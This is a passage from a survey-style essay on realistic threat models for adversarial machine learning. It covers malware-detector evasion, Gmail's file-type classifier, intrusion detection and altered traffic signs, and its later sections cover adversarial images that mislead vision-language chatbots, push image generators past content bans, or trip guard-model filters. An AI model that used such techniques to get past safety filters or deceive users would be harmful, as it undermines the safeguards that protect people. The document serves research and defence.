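| Non-suspicious input | The attacker | The look or sound of a genuine input |
| Content- or payload-constrained input | The attacker | A kind of content, or a working function |
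| Unconstrained input | The attacker | Nothing |

### Who is watching

An attacker limited to indistinguishable changes may alter the given input only in ways that a person comparing it with the original could not detect. This limit assumes an opponent who has the original, and whether any real attacker faces one is a separate question.

An attacker who only has to preserve the content has far more freedom. Suppose someone illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match, and the platform's software compares streams with the copyrighted broadcast. The stream has to show that match, but people watching for free want the attacker to succeed and will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border. Pirates have got past such software by filming a television screen, or by hiding a film inside a 360-degree video.

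The same rules apply to someone who posts compromising pictures of a person they want to harass. The picture must clearly show the victim for the harassment to work, but it can look as cropped or discoloured as the attacker likes. The people who see it are bystanders who neither help the attacker nor try to catch them.

In the non-suspicious class, the attacker must again avoid alerting a human observer, but the observer has nothing to compare the input with. Researchers have made sounds that people can't understand but that voice assistants act on, so a voicemail or a television advertisement might unlock a door or order goods. Others have hidden commands in recordings that stay 99% similar to the original. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this scenario assumes somebody is in earshot, since otherwise the attacker could simply speak the command. It also assumes that the assistant doesn't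 confirm the order aloud, since that would reveal the attack however innocent it sounded. Even then, it isn't obvious that a listener would find a short burst of noise more suspicious than a slightly altered recording.

A disguise that defeats a face watchlist belongs here too. Suppose a group of people is banned from a building and wants to get any one member inside. Cameras compare every visitor with the watchlist. Guards don't know the faces on it, but they make sure visitors keep their faces visible, and they watch for odd behaviour. The group can choose whichever member is easiest to disguise and use any disguise that passes for a real, mostly uncovered face. The disguised face can differ from the undisguised one by any amount, because no guard sees both. Without the guards, the visitor could wear anything, and the attack would be unconstrained.

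Spammers need their message to carry an advertisement, but it can be any advertisement in any form. Many draw images from scratch, so there is no original to measure a change against. The recipient has to be able to read the result but may well find it strange, which the spammer can accept as long as a few people still buy. People who post banned images merely to offend have the same freedom, except that some of their audience are opponents who can report them.

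Malware also belongs in this class, but the constraint is on what the program does instead of on readable content. The action space is every program that runs and does the intended damage. The file's appearance hardly matters, because usually no person judges it. This is why the five classes are only roughly in order of freedom. A malware author can use a strange-looking program that would be useless to an attacker who must avoid suspicion, but can't use an innocent-looking program that does nothing, which would suit that other attacker.

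A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition has the most freedom. The thief can present a photograph, a mask or a sculpture as often as the phone allows, with nobody else present. Gilmer and colleagues cite a successful attack on the iPhone X, which checks a depth image of the face as well as an ordinary one.

### Limits set by physics and software

The thief still has to make the mask, and the tools available limit what it can look like. Make-up, for example, restricts which faces a person can put on. Gilmer and colleagues keep these limits separate from the five classes because they come from the attacker's tools and apply whether or not anyone is watching.

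A change that works in a digital image can also fail on a physical object. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on face recognition that used printed spectacle frames. The attack's designers had to use colours a printer can produce and find a pattern that still worked when the wearer turned their head. A change in the lighting or the distance from the camera could still make it fail.

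Attackers face stricter limits when they modify software. The attacker in the linear-classifier example changed a malicious file's three features directly. Normally an attacker can't do that, because the detector computes the features from the file. The attacker has to edit the file so that the detector computes the right features, and there may be no working program that has them. *Tarallo* (2025) attacks detectors that use the sequence of calls a program makes to the operating system. According to the paper, the main difference from computer vision is that many points in the space of features correspond to no valid program.

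Pierazzi and colleagues call the lists of numbers the feature space and the real objects (files, packets, sounds, faces) the problem space. For digital images the two are almost the same, because an attacker can set any pixel to any whole number from 0 to 255 without changing its neighbours, and the result is always an image. Researchers who moved from images to malware often kept working in the feature space, where the mathematics is convenient, without ever building the malware.

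### Four conditions on a real attack

To describe attacks that produce a real object, Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions:

- **Available transformations.** The attacker can make some changes and not others. Adding code to a program is fairly safe, for example, while removing code may break it.
- **Preserved semantics.** The altered object must still do its job. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so in practice this means passing a set of tests.
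- **Plausibility.** The object must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The attack must survive whatever happens to the object before the model receives it, such as image compression or the removal of code that never runs.

An earlier attack on Android malware detectors shows how the last condition can fail. It added single lines to the manifest, a file that lists an app's components and the permissions it requests. The malware still worked, but a defender could undo the attack by deleting permissions the app never uses.

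The conditions fit together in one formula. Let z be the original object, T a sequence of changes, and φ the program that turns an object into features. Let f be a score that falls below zero when the model gives the label the attacker wants. The attacker looks for

T* = the sequence of available changes that minimises f(φ(T(z)))

subject to the other three conditions: T(z) passes every test of function, a person would accept it as genuine, and preprocessing leaves it as it was.

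The standard rules are a special case of this. In the usual attack on images, the limit on the size of the change, epsilon, stands in for two of the conditions. It is supposed to guarantee that the picture still shows a panda and that nobody will find it odd. The range of pixel values determines which changes are available, and most papers ignore preprocessing, so epsilon can describe nearly the whole action space. In other domains, the size of a change can be a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. Malware can still work after enormous changes, or break when a single byte changes.

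One change to a real object usually alters several features. Suppose a detector gives an Android app a score of 0.6, where anything above zero means malicious, and a certain web address, common in harmless apps, would lower the score by 0.8. By itself, the address would bring the score to −0.2 and the app would pass. But the attacker copies the address from a harmless app along with the code around it. That code also refers to the phone's identity, which adds 0.5, and sends a web request, which adds 0.1. The score ends at 0.4, and the detector still catches the app. These numbers are invented, but *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) shows a transplanted web address bringing in an unwanted telephony component and an extra web-request call in this way.

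Pierazzi and colleagues call such extras side-effect features. If x is the original list of features and δ is the change the attacker wanted, the real object has features x + δ + η, where η is the side effects. These can help or hurt the attacker. In software, the attacker can rarely calculate them in advance and has to build the object to find out what they are.

The paper proves that a real attack exists only if a feature-space attack exists, provided that the feature-space search covers every list of features that a permitted change could produce. It also proves the converse, but under the much stronger assumption that for every allowed list of features the attacker can build a valid object with exactly those features. This assumption roughly holds for digital images but seldom for software. *Phantomware* (2026) adds that a detector may correctly label every working variant of a malicious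 program, in which case there is no adversarial example for any algorithm to find.

A feature-space search can therefore rule attacks out only if it covers a large enough region, and it can't show that attacks are possible. Searching the inputs within epsilon of a malicious file usually does neither, because that set includes lists of features that no program has and leaves out most of the working programs an attacker could write.

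### Testing the conditions on Android malware

Pierazzi and colleagues tried to satisfy all four conditions at once. They attacked DREBIN, a linear classifier that checks which of a long list of components an Android app contains, and a hardened version called Sec-SVM. Sec-SVM spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features to flip the decision. They trained both on apps from 2017 and 2018, from a collection of about 170,000 apps, roughly a tenth of which were malware.

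Their attack transplants pieces of code from harmless apps into malware. It places each piece behind a condition that is always false, so the code never runs and the malware behaves as before. They wrote these conditions so that automatic analysis can't easily tell that the code is dead, which stops a defender from stripping it out. To avoid suspicion, the attack rejects any piece that would add more than one new permission or a permission that Android classes as dangerous.

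Every app that the attack built got past both classifiers. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. Evading Sec-SVM, the hardened classifier, required changing more features, as its designers had intended. This made little difference to the attacker, because a single transplant brings many features with it, and the finished apps were similar in size and complexity to those that evaded the ordinary classifier. The number of changed features was therefore a misleading measure that overstated Sec-SVM's security.

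The 100% figure excludes apps on which the code-analysis tool crashed. It also depends on the altered malware still working. To check this, the researchers relied on the new code never running and confirmed that the altered apps would install and start on a simulated phone. But malware often works in the background, so an app can open normally after an edit has disabled the part that steals data. Scano and colleagues reviewed this attack and nine others on Android detectors and found no test that could reliably confirm that the malicious behaviour had survived. They also found that transplanting large pieces of code often produced apps that wouldn't build or run, and concluded that earlier papers had overestimated their success rates.

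This weakens the estimate of how often such attacks succeed, but they can still work. Scano and colleagues then built their own attack, compared each app's behaviour before and after the changes, and still evaded the detectors they tested at high rates.

### Sending malware through Gmail

DREBIN is a research classifier. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked the system that checks Gmail attachments. They worked at Google and Google DeepMind, had the Gmail team's permission, and sent files only to accounts they controlled.

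Thorough malware scanning takes too much time and computing power to run in full on every attachment, so Gmail scans in steps. A quick scan looks for known malware. If it finds nothing, other software identifies the file type and passes the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. A neural network called Magika does part of this sorting. The researchers attacked Magika rather than the scanners. A malicious PDF sent to the scanner for Windows programs may well get through, and fooling Magika is much easier than fooling the PDF scanner.

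Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, in three blocks of 512 from the beginning, middle and end. Google had published the model, and Gmail was using the same version, so the researchers could compute gradients on their own machines. Their method looks for the bytes that most influence the result, tries other values for them and keeps the best.

An initial attack on the file-type classifier Magika did not require the altered files to still open. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of 1,130 files, ten of each type it recognised. This is effectively a feature-space attack, since many of the altered files might have been useless.

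For the file to be usable, the victim's operating system must also recognise it, so a PDF has to begin with the characters that mark it as one. The program that opens the file must find it valid, with any lengths and checksums recorded inside correct. The researchers therefore changed only bytes that such programs ignore, such as comments in a PDF or spare text in a picture file. Changing 13 bytes achieved a 90% success rate across seven common formats, and with more changes the attack worked on every file. Keeping the files valid roughly doubled or tripled the number of changes needed, though the two tests used different mixes of files.

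They then tested the full attack on Gmail with one malicious PDF, chosen because popular antivirus programs didn't recognise it. Gmail also has rules based on file names and appears to send anything ending in ".pdf" to its PDF scanner, whatever Magika outputs, so the researchers removed the ending. Gmail delivered the file, and a computer running Ubuntu 22 opened it in the PDF viewer. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the victim to put the ending back. The experiment shows that a malicious file can reach an inbox this way, but the 90% figure applies to Magika, not to Gmail as a whole.

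Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that counting altered bytes is an odd way to measure an attack on a malware detector. A file with 1,000 altered bytes is just as malicious as one with ten, and no more conspicuous, because nobody reads the bytes. They kept the count because it gives a rough idea of difficulty and lets them compare defences.

One defence they tried shows what goes wrong when a limit like this isn't based on what the attacker can do. They used adversarial training to make a model that could withstand a set number of changed bytes. When an attacker changed more bytes than that, the attack succeeded almost every time. Raising the limit reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% with training against ten changed bytes, and to below 90% with 15. Yet in most document, program and media formats, an attacker can free up at least 2,000 of the first 2,048 bytes for changes, including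 more than 460 of the 512 that Magika reads at the start of the file.

The defence that Gmail adopted scrambles the file's bytes in blocks of 16 before the model reads them, using a secret key and one round of the encryption standard AES. The model learns to classify the scrambled version. More rounds would hide the patterns from the model as well. To simulate a well-funded attacker who doesn't have the key, the researchers trained 512 substitute models with other keys, looked for changes that fooled all of them, and tried these on the protected model. Changing 50 bytes now succeeded only 20% of the time.

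The drop from 90% at 13 bytes to 20% at 50 compares attackers with different knowledge. Before the change, the attacker had the model that Gmail was using, but afterwards had to guess at it. According to Nasr and colleagues, someone with full access to the new system could still defeat it, and large numbers of random changes can also cause errors. They wanted only to make attacking Magika hard enough that it would no longer be the weakest part of the system.

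### Network intrusion detection

An intruder on a network controls only one side of an exchange between two machines, whereas a malware author controls the whole file. Intrusion detection systems watch network traffic and alert administrators when something looks wrong. Those that use machine learning often summarise each exchange as a list of features, such as how long it lasted, how many packets it contained and the time between them. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) reviews attacks on such systems and reports that in most published research, the attacks change these lists directly. An outsider can't do that, because the lists exist only inside the defender's system.

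Many of the altered lists also describe traffic that could not exist. Suppose an intruder sends 11 packets at intervals of 0.1 seconds, for a total of one second. An attack in the feature space might raise the duration to 1.2 seconds and lower the average interval to 0.08 seconds because the detector is then less likely to flag the traffic. But 11 packets at that interval would take only 0.8 seconds. To get both values, the intruder would have to send 16 packets, and the higher packet count could get the traffic flagged. The extra packets are what Pierazzi and colleagues call a side effect.

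Other features can hardly be changed. Some flags can only be 0 or 1, and some protocol numbers have no meaning. The timing and size of the replies depend on the machine under attack. Even a feature the intruder controls may be risky to change. If the lengths in a packet's header are wrong, the receiving computer throws the packet away. If the intruder rewrites the text of a malicious database command, the command will probably no longer do any harm.

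The intruder also gets no feedback. A spammer can check whether a post appeared, but an intrusion detection system reports to administrators, not to the sender. This rules out attacks that improve an input over many queries, unless the attacker has insider access. Some papers assume that the attacker has taken control of the detection system and can read its output. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that such an attacker could evade it by trial and error and would have little use for gradients.

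They looked for published attacks that use real packets, keep the traffic both valid and harmful, and need no inside knowledge of the model. They single out three, each of which has a catch:

- One attack pads packets with between 1 and 100 random bytes and hopes for the best. Anyone who controls an infected computer can do this, but padding can also make the traffic easier to detect, and the attacker won't find out.
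- Another infers what the detector is doing from signs such as response times and processor load. These signs also vary with the amount of traffic and the hardware, and collecting enough of them means staying on the network for a long time, which raises the risk of discovery.
- The third trains a substitute detector on traffic captured from infected machines, then changes only the duration, packet count and number of bytes. It assumes that the attacker has half of the target's training data.

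elShehaby and Matrawy still think that all three could do serious damage. Their claim is that published success rates say little about what an outsider could achieve.

They also tested how quickly an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. They built three detectors, retrained them daily on traffic recorded in 2018, and attacked them with gradients from the current day, the day before and two days before. Current gradients sharply reduced the accuracy of all three. Against gradients one or two days old, the detectors stayed more than 90% accurate, although the retraining data had included no adversarial examples. This suggests that an attack may fail if the attacker needs a day or two to turn gradients into packets. However, the experiment covered only three days, and an attacker might do better by looking for changes that fool several versions of the model at once, as Nasr and colleagues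 did with Magika.

Even researchers who make these criticisms still use the feature space. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), elShehaby and Matrawy test about 2,200 detector configurations against an attacker who knows the whole model and can edit its features directly. They call this access highly unrealistic but say they were deliberately generous, because a detector that withstands such an attacker should do even better against a weaker one.

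A result against an attacker who is assumed to be stronger carries over to a weaker one only if the first can do everything the second can. Here the attacker knows far more than an intruder would, but the largest reported change lets each numerical feature move by half its standard deviation. A real intruder who isn't in a hurry can slow a transfer down or pad it by much more than that.

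## Does any attacker need a change that people cannot see?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that someone would want to attack, and where the attack would fail if a person could tell the altered input from the original. In July 2018, they reported that they hadn't found a compelling example, although machine learning was already in wide commercial use.

Subtlety often helps an attacker, because a subtle attack is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone spots it. But an attacker who only prefers subtlety can make a visible change or start from a different input if no invisible change works. The standard rules forbid both. To test whether a proposed attacker needs an invisible change, one has to ask what the attacker loses if somebody notices, and whether there is an easier way to get the same result.

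### The usual examples

Defence papers most often mention a stop sign that someone has altered slightly so that self-driving cars don't recognise it. Anyone who wants cars to crash at a junction could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking it down works against every model, from every angle and in any light, and that people already knock signs over. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind also blows signs down.

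One advantage of a sign that looks normal is that nobody will report it. But the attacker could get most of that advantage with stickers that look like ordinary vandalism. The best-known experiments on altered stop signs used conspicuous stickers, so they didn't follow the standard rules either.

In another example, a fraudster alters a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount than the one written on it. An invisible change is a drawback here because a bank clerk who looks at the image will see the true amount and reverse the payment. The fraudster would do better with an ordinary forgery that also fools the clerk.

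The printed spectacle frames have a similar problem when an intruder wears them to pass for someone who is allowed through an access gate. If a guard compares the visitor with the photograph that the system has matched, the frames are useless, whereas a good mask would have fooled both the guard and the system. If nobody makes the comparison, the intruder only has to avoid looking odd.

The licence plate example is harder to dismiss. Researchers had suggested that a driver might alter a plate so that traffic cameras misread it but people could still read it normally, in case the police stopped the car for some other reason. Gilmer and colleagues replied that people can review the photographs, and that anyone fined by mistake can challenge the fine in court. A misreading would therefore only guarantee that a person looked at the plate. The driver would do better to hide the plate from people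 too, with a retractable cover or mud.

That reply assumes that the camera issues fines. Police in the United States now also use cameras that record every passing car, such as those made by Flock, and a misread plate in such a log may not prompt anyone to check. The musician and engineer Benn Jordan has designed a decal of small dots to confuse these cameras. According to Carscoops, people can still read the plate, and most would probably not spot the decal without help. Jordan's motive is protest, and The Decoder reports that he cites a family whom police held at gunpoint after a plate reader made an error.

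Drivers also have a legal reason to avoid attention. Ban the Cams' *Florida Criminalizes License Plate Obscuring, Expanding the State's Surveillance Grid* (2025), an article on a campaign site, describes a law that took effect in October 2025 and made hiding a plate a crime rather than a traffic offence. Using mud or a cover is now riskier in Florida, although the law's wording may well apply to the decal too.

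Protesters have found cheaper methods. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) describes a man who blocks a camera with a sign on the end of a roof rake. This works on only one camera, and only while he stands there, so it does little for a driver who passes many cameras a day and doesn't want the journey recorded.

So this driver has a reason to keep the change inconspicuous. But a police officer has no clean copy of the plate to compare it with, so the plate can look different from before as long as it still looks like a normal plate.

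### Advertisements that slip past a blocker

A direct reply to the 2018 challenge appeared within months. Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *AdVersarial*, studied ad-blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance, and called them a "perfect example" of a system to which the small-change rules apply. They gave three reasons:

- The blocker runs on the user's own computer, so an advertising network can download it and study its classifier.
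- The network has to show the advertisement its client paid for, and can't keep trying new ones until one gets through.
- The user should not notice the change.

Attacks on seven visual ad detectors succeeded every time. A single pattern also worked on nearly every combination of website and advertisement.

The first two reasons are sound, and the second includes a starting point that the attacker didn't choose, which most examples lack. The third is weaker. Once the advertisement appears, the user knows that the blocker has missed it. The network has to avoid advertisements that look broken or lack the label that advertising rules require. That rules out ugly changes but allows visible ones, such as a different background.

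The network has an easier way to get past some blockers. Many blockers read a page's code, and Facebook has repeatedly evaded one by rewriting the code behind the word "Sponsored". This doesn't work on a blocker that examines the page as the user sees it, so the network has to fool that blocker's classifier.

### Altered traffic signs and real cars

Altered traffic signs became a popular research subject despite the objection that an attacker could just knock them down. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether the published attacks work on cars that people can buy. They used four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, which gave five combinations of car and sign type.

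They chose three published attacks that use plainly visible printed patches to hide a sign from a detector. Since the cars' software is secret, they designed each patch to fool one of two public models and hoped that it would also fool the cars, which is known as a transfer attack. The three attacks, two models and five pairs made 30 combinations, and the researchers drove past the sign three times for each.

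Only two of the 30 combinations (6.7%) worked, whereas the original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transfers between research models. Both hid the stop sign from the same car on all three runs. One came from the attack with the lowest reported transfer rate, 18.9%. The attack with the highest, 89.8%, had previously fooled an unnamed commercial car but failed on all four cars in this test.

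One likely reason is that some cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it. Wang and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during the whole approach, because a single clear view is enough for the car to store the sign. Making a car detect a sign that doesn't exist is much easier, since the attack has to work only once.

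The usual measure of success doesn't show this difference because it averages over video frames. An attack that always fails in the first half of the approach and always works in the second half scores 50%. Against a car that remembers signs, an attack with those results would succeed 0% of the time if its goal were to hide a sign and 100% of the time if its goal were to invent one.

Wang and colleagues therefore divided the approach into stretches, each as long as the distance the car covers in the time it needs to memorise a sign. If f₁ to fₘ are the attack's success rates in the m stretches, then

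success at hiding a sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

success at inventing a sign = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

Over five stretches, a hiding attack that succeeds 80% of the time in each works 33% of the time overall (0.8⁵), because it must succeed in all of them. An attack that invents a sign needs to succeed in just one, so with a 20% success rate in each stretch it works 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

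Recalculation lowered the white-box rates of the three hiding attacks from 57%, 87% and 48% to 7%, 45% and 5%. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, the attack that fell to 5% fooled the model in only 3% of frames.

These new figures are rough. Multiplying the rates treats each stretch as an independent trial, but a patch that works at 20 metres in a certain light probably also works at 15. If so, the true rate is higher. The result also depends heavily on how quickly a car memorises a sign. The experiments showed only that one second is enough, and the researchers averaged over times from 0.05 seconds to one second. At 30 miles per hour, the last 30 metres divide into about two stretches if memorising takes one second and about 45 if it takes 0.05 seconds.

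Memory can't explain all of the failed attacks either. The patches fooled only one car, which has a memory for stop signs, and all six attacks failed on the car without this memory. For safety, the researchers drove at only five miles per hour, which gave the cars about six times as long to detect the sign as they would have at 30. The patches might work better at normal speeds.

The comparison with the simpler attack of knocking the sign down still holds, because a fallen sign is out of view of every car for the whole approach.

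### Distance is a poor guide to what people see

If an attacker does need a change that nobody notices, epsilon is supposed to guarantee it, but Gilmer and colleagues objected that l_p distance is a poor measure of what people see. Hardly anyone can tell when a picture moves one pixel to the right, yet wherever it has a sharp edge between black and white, some pixels change by the full 255 steps, about 32 times the usual limit of 8.

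Pictures at the same l_2 distance from an original can also differ greatly in how much they look like it. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) adds that a change can be small in norm but obvious to a person, for example when someone removes a few important edges. Raising epsilon doesn't solve this, because a larger limit allows more changes that people notice as well as more that they don't.

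Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured the mismatch. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and used the arrow keys to strengthen a change step by step until they could just see it. The researchers tested ten kinds of change, including two adversarial ones. They analysed results from 42 participants after excluding 26 who had failed attention checks.

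The just-noticeable versions of the panda were at very different distances from the original, whereas they would all be at the same distance if some l_p norm matched human vision. In the l_1 norm, which adds up all the changes, the typical participant noticed scattered coloured dots at a total of 8,928 steps, but noticed the pattern from the fast gradient sign method only at 1,068,581, about 120 times as many.

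Another comparison ruled out every value of p at once. When an attacker changes s colour values by the same amount a, the distance is

‖δ‖ₚ = a × s^(1/p)

so two changes with the same s and the same a are equally large in every l_p norm. The researchers changed 288 red values in the picture of the cat, either scattered at random or around its eyes. The typical participant noticed the scattered changes at 62 steps and the ones around the eyes at 37. People look at eyes, and no l_p norm takes account of where a change is.

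The panda picture has 268,203 colour values, so a total change of 1,068,581 steps averages about four steps per value, half of what the usual limit of eight allows. The test was demanding, because participants were looking for a change and could return to the original at any time, but a claim that two pictures are "indistinguishable" should hold up under a demanding test.

Researchers seem to have adopted pixel norms mostly by habit. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with over 100 citations, used these norms. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms matched human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

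It isn't clear what should replace l_p norms. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) also found them unsuitable in a viewing experiment, and recommended established measures of image quality instead. But Sen and colleagues tested one such measure, structural similarity, and found that it didn't match their participants' judgements either. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proposes LPIPS, a distance computed by a neural network. A limit based on true perceptual distance would allow nearly all small l_p changes and small shifts, and exclude conspicuous patches. But the network that computes the distance may itself be vulnerable to adversarial examples, as Gilmer and colleagues had foreseen.

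### When people trust a model's account of a picture

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) gives the best answer so far to the 2018 challenge. It examines vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. People use these models as authorities when they ask Grok, the chatbot on X, whether a news photograph is real, or ask ChatGPT which of two watches to buy.

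The paper describes an adversary who supplies the picture and sometimes the question, a model that answers, and an observer who sees the result. An attack succeeds only if the model's answer serves the adversary's purpose and the exchange looks to the observer as the adversary wants it to. The observer is usually a person who can see the picture and assumes that the model sees the same thing. If the picture looks tampered with, they have a reason to doubt the answer.

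To work out the most such attacks could achieve, Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker who can show the person any picture and the model any other, and who sometimes chooses the question as well. The model still answers honestly, which limits what the attacker can get. For example, no picture will make a model with access to current news answer "Elon Musk" when someone asks who died today.

An attacker who also controls the question has more options. Suppose a person sees a headline about the death of a famous billionaire, while the model perceives a portrait of Musk. Asked "who is it?", the model answers "Musk", which is correct for the portrait, and the person wrongly concludes that Musk has died. If this imaginary attacker can't produce a given result, no real attack of this kind can.

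The real attacks used basic techniques that researchers had known for years. The altered pictures were made using public models, then transferred to six commercial or openly available models, including GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2, and to three image generators. Most tests used the familiar limit of 8/255.

| Test | Systems | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model names the celebrity the attacker chose | 4 chat models | 22–54% |
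| Model fails to name the right celebrity | the same 4 | 84–96% |
| Model calls a photograph of a historical event fake | 6 chat models | 38–100% |
| Generator agrees to redraw an explicit picture | 3 image generators | 70–100% |
| Generator edits a picture of a public figure despite a ban | 1 image generator | 86% |

The identity tests left out GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which refused to identify people. The test of historical photographs used only eight pictures, with five attempts on each.

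The first two rows give the targeted and untargeted success rates of the same attack. Liu and Lao (2026) argue that published success rates of 60–80% for attacks on such models mix the two outcomes. A smear works only if the model names the intended victim, so the relevant range is 22–54%.

The high rates for image generators don't help to answer the 2018 challenge, because someone who wants a generator to redraw a banned picture only has to deceive the software. The banned content must remain recognisable, and Zhang and colleagues checked that it did, but the picture could otherwise look as odd as the attacker liked. The argument that attackers need an unseen change therefore depends on the other tests, in which a person has to believe the answer.

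The rates in those tests count only the models' answers, not how many people would have noticed the change, which is the paper's second condition. The researchers admit that their changes are "not fully imperceptible" and that an attentive user might detect some of them. When shown an original and its altered version, three of the models first took them for two different people. When asked which picture had been manipulated, they then picked the right one because of its visible noise.

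Smaller changes worked much less well. At 4/255, about the smallest change that participants in the panda experiment could see, almost no attempt made a model name the chosen celebrity. However, altering a picture of a watch by that amount did change most models' shopping advice. Pictures with a lot of text, such as medicine boxes, needed 32/255, because the models could otherwise read the words. Long answers can also expose an attack. In one test, Grok mistook a common painkiller for an acne drug and warned that it was unsafe in pregnancy, but the answer also named the acne drug.

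Zhang and colleagues reply that an attack can succeed even if it fools only some people. A seller still gains if half of the customers notice nothing, and a rumour can spread before anyone corrects it. This is a good reason to take the threat seriously, but it weakens the claim that these attackers need an invisible change. They do better when fewer people notice, as the 2018 paper had already accepted for attackers in general.

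This attack does at least pass the test that the stop sign attack failed, because the obvious shortcut works less well. Anyone can forge a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, but a reader who doubts it can ask the chatbot the same question. In this attack, the chatbot itself gives the false answer.

### Harmless pictures that set off safety filters

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) describes an attacker who relies on strangers to submit altered images. Many services run a guard model, a separate program that screens pictures and text before they reach the main model. The attacker, perhaps a rival company, alters harmless photographs so that the guard model classifies them as violent or sexual, then posts them where people look for free images. When someone uses one in an ordinary request, the service refuses the request. Enough refusals may drive customers away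 or lead the service's operator to switch the guard model off.

The attacker has to avoid conspicuous changes, because people won't download or share a landscape that looks damaged. Shi and colleagues make this an explicit condition of the attack. They altered 200 everyday pictures and tested them on four openly available guard models, using questions the attacker hadn't seen. The guard models rejected the pictures in about 70–81% of cases when changes were limited to 8/255, and in 76–86% when the limit was 16/255.

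The attack requires full access to the guard model. Pictures made for one model fooled the others only 0.7–3.7% of the time, so a company that keeps its filter secret is at little risk from this version. The researchers present the low figure as an advantage, since a rival company using the attack wouldn't want to trigger its own filter.

They also describe the altered pictures as visually indistinguishable from the originals. Their evidence is a few examples and average LPIPS distances of 0.21 and 0.31 for the two limits, not a test with viewers. The larger limit is four times the level at which people noticed the pattern on the panda. But those people could compare the altered picture with the original, and someone who finds a photograph online normally can't.

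### Is the 2018 challenge met?

In these studies, unlike in the stop sign and cheque examples, someone would spoil the attack by noticing it. Potential attackers also have plausible motives, such as selling a bad watch or avoiding a surveillance network. Apart from Jordan's decal, these attacks are researchers' demonstrations, but Gilmer and colleagues had asked only for a realistic example, which need not be an actual crime.

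However, these attackers usually need a non-suspicious input rather than one indistinguishable from the original, because the person looking at it seldom has the original. Most of them can also choose the starting image. The rival company can pick any landscape, and the dishonest seller can photograph the watch again in better light. An advertising network with a fixed advertisement, or someone spreading doubt about one famous photograph, fits the standard rules more closely. Even they could crop the picture or change its colours by far more than epsilon allows, as long as the result still looked right.

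The studies therefore don't show that the l_p bound describes what an attacker may do. The researchers who carried out the attacks adjusted the bound as needed, raising it from 8/255 to 32/255 when the medicine boxes proved difficult. A successful attack within a small bound still proves that a change few people would notice is enough to cause the error. A failed attack within the same bound is much less informative, because a real attacker could exceed the bound by shifting the picture one pixel.

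## What does the attacker know, and who moves first?

Within a given action space, an attacker's chances depend on what they know about the system, what they can learn by using it, and whether they can wait until the defender has finished building it. An advertising network, for example, can download an ad-blocker and inspect its classifier. The researchers who tried to hide road signs from cars couldn't see the cars' software, so they designed their patches on other models, and 28 of their 30 combinations failed.

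### Knowledge and access

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists what a defender might reveal or hide: the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), its weights, the training algorithm, the training data, and any random numbers the system draws while it runs. Attackers of deployed systems also need to know which features the system extracts and what happens to an input before the model receives it. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that someone who knows a model perfectly but knows nothing about its preprocessing has only limited knowledge of the system. An attacker's knowledge of the defence can also range from knowing that it exists, to knowing how it works, to knowing its exact settings.

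An attacker who knows nothing about a model may still be able to query it, and how much they learn depends on how many queries they can make and what the model returns. The linear classifier described earlier gives the malicious file (0.4, 0.6, 0.3) a score of 0.08. An attacker who sees scores can raise the first feature by 0.1, get 0.13, and conclude that its weight is 0.5. Two more queries reveal the other two weights. An attacker who sees only labels gets "malicious" for all four queries and learns almost nothing. To learn more, they have to change a feature until the label flips, then narrow down the point where it does.

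Poor feedback seems to slow attackers down rather than stop them, provided nobody limits their queries. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, compiled published results on undefended classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One attack with access only to labels caused errors on 99.5% of pictures, one with access to scores caused errors on 98.5%, and those with access to the weights caused errors on between 95.6% and 100%. The comparison is rough because the attacks used different models and different limits, and such classifiers get about a quarter of the pictures wrong even without an attack.

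Some attackers get no direct reply at all. Apruzzese and colleagues distinguish three kinds of system by what users can see:

- **Open** systems have public source code, like the driving software OpenPilot.
- **Closed** systems hide their code and components, but users can send inputs and see outputs. Some are free to use, like Google Translate, while others charge a fee or limit queries.
- **Invisible** systems show their outputs only to administrators. Ordinary users may not know whether the system did anything, when, why, or what changed. Facebook's layered spam defence is one example.

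### What do "white-box" and "black-box" mean?

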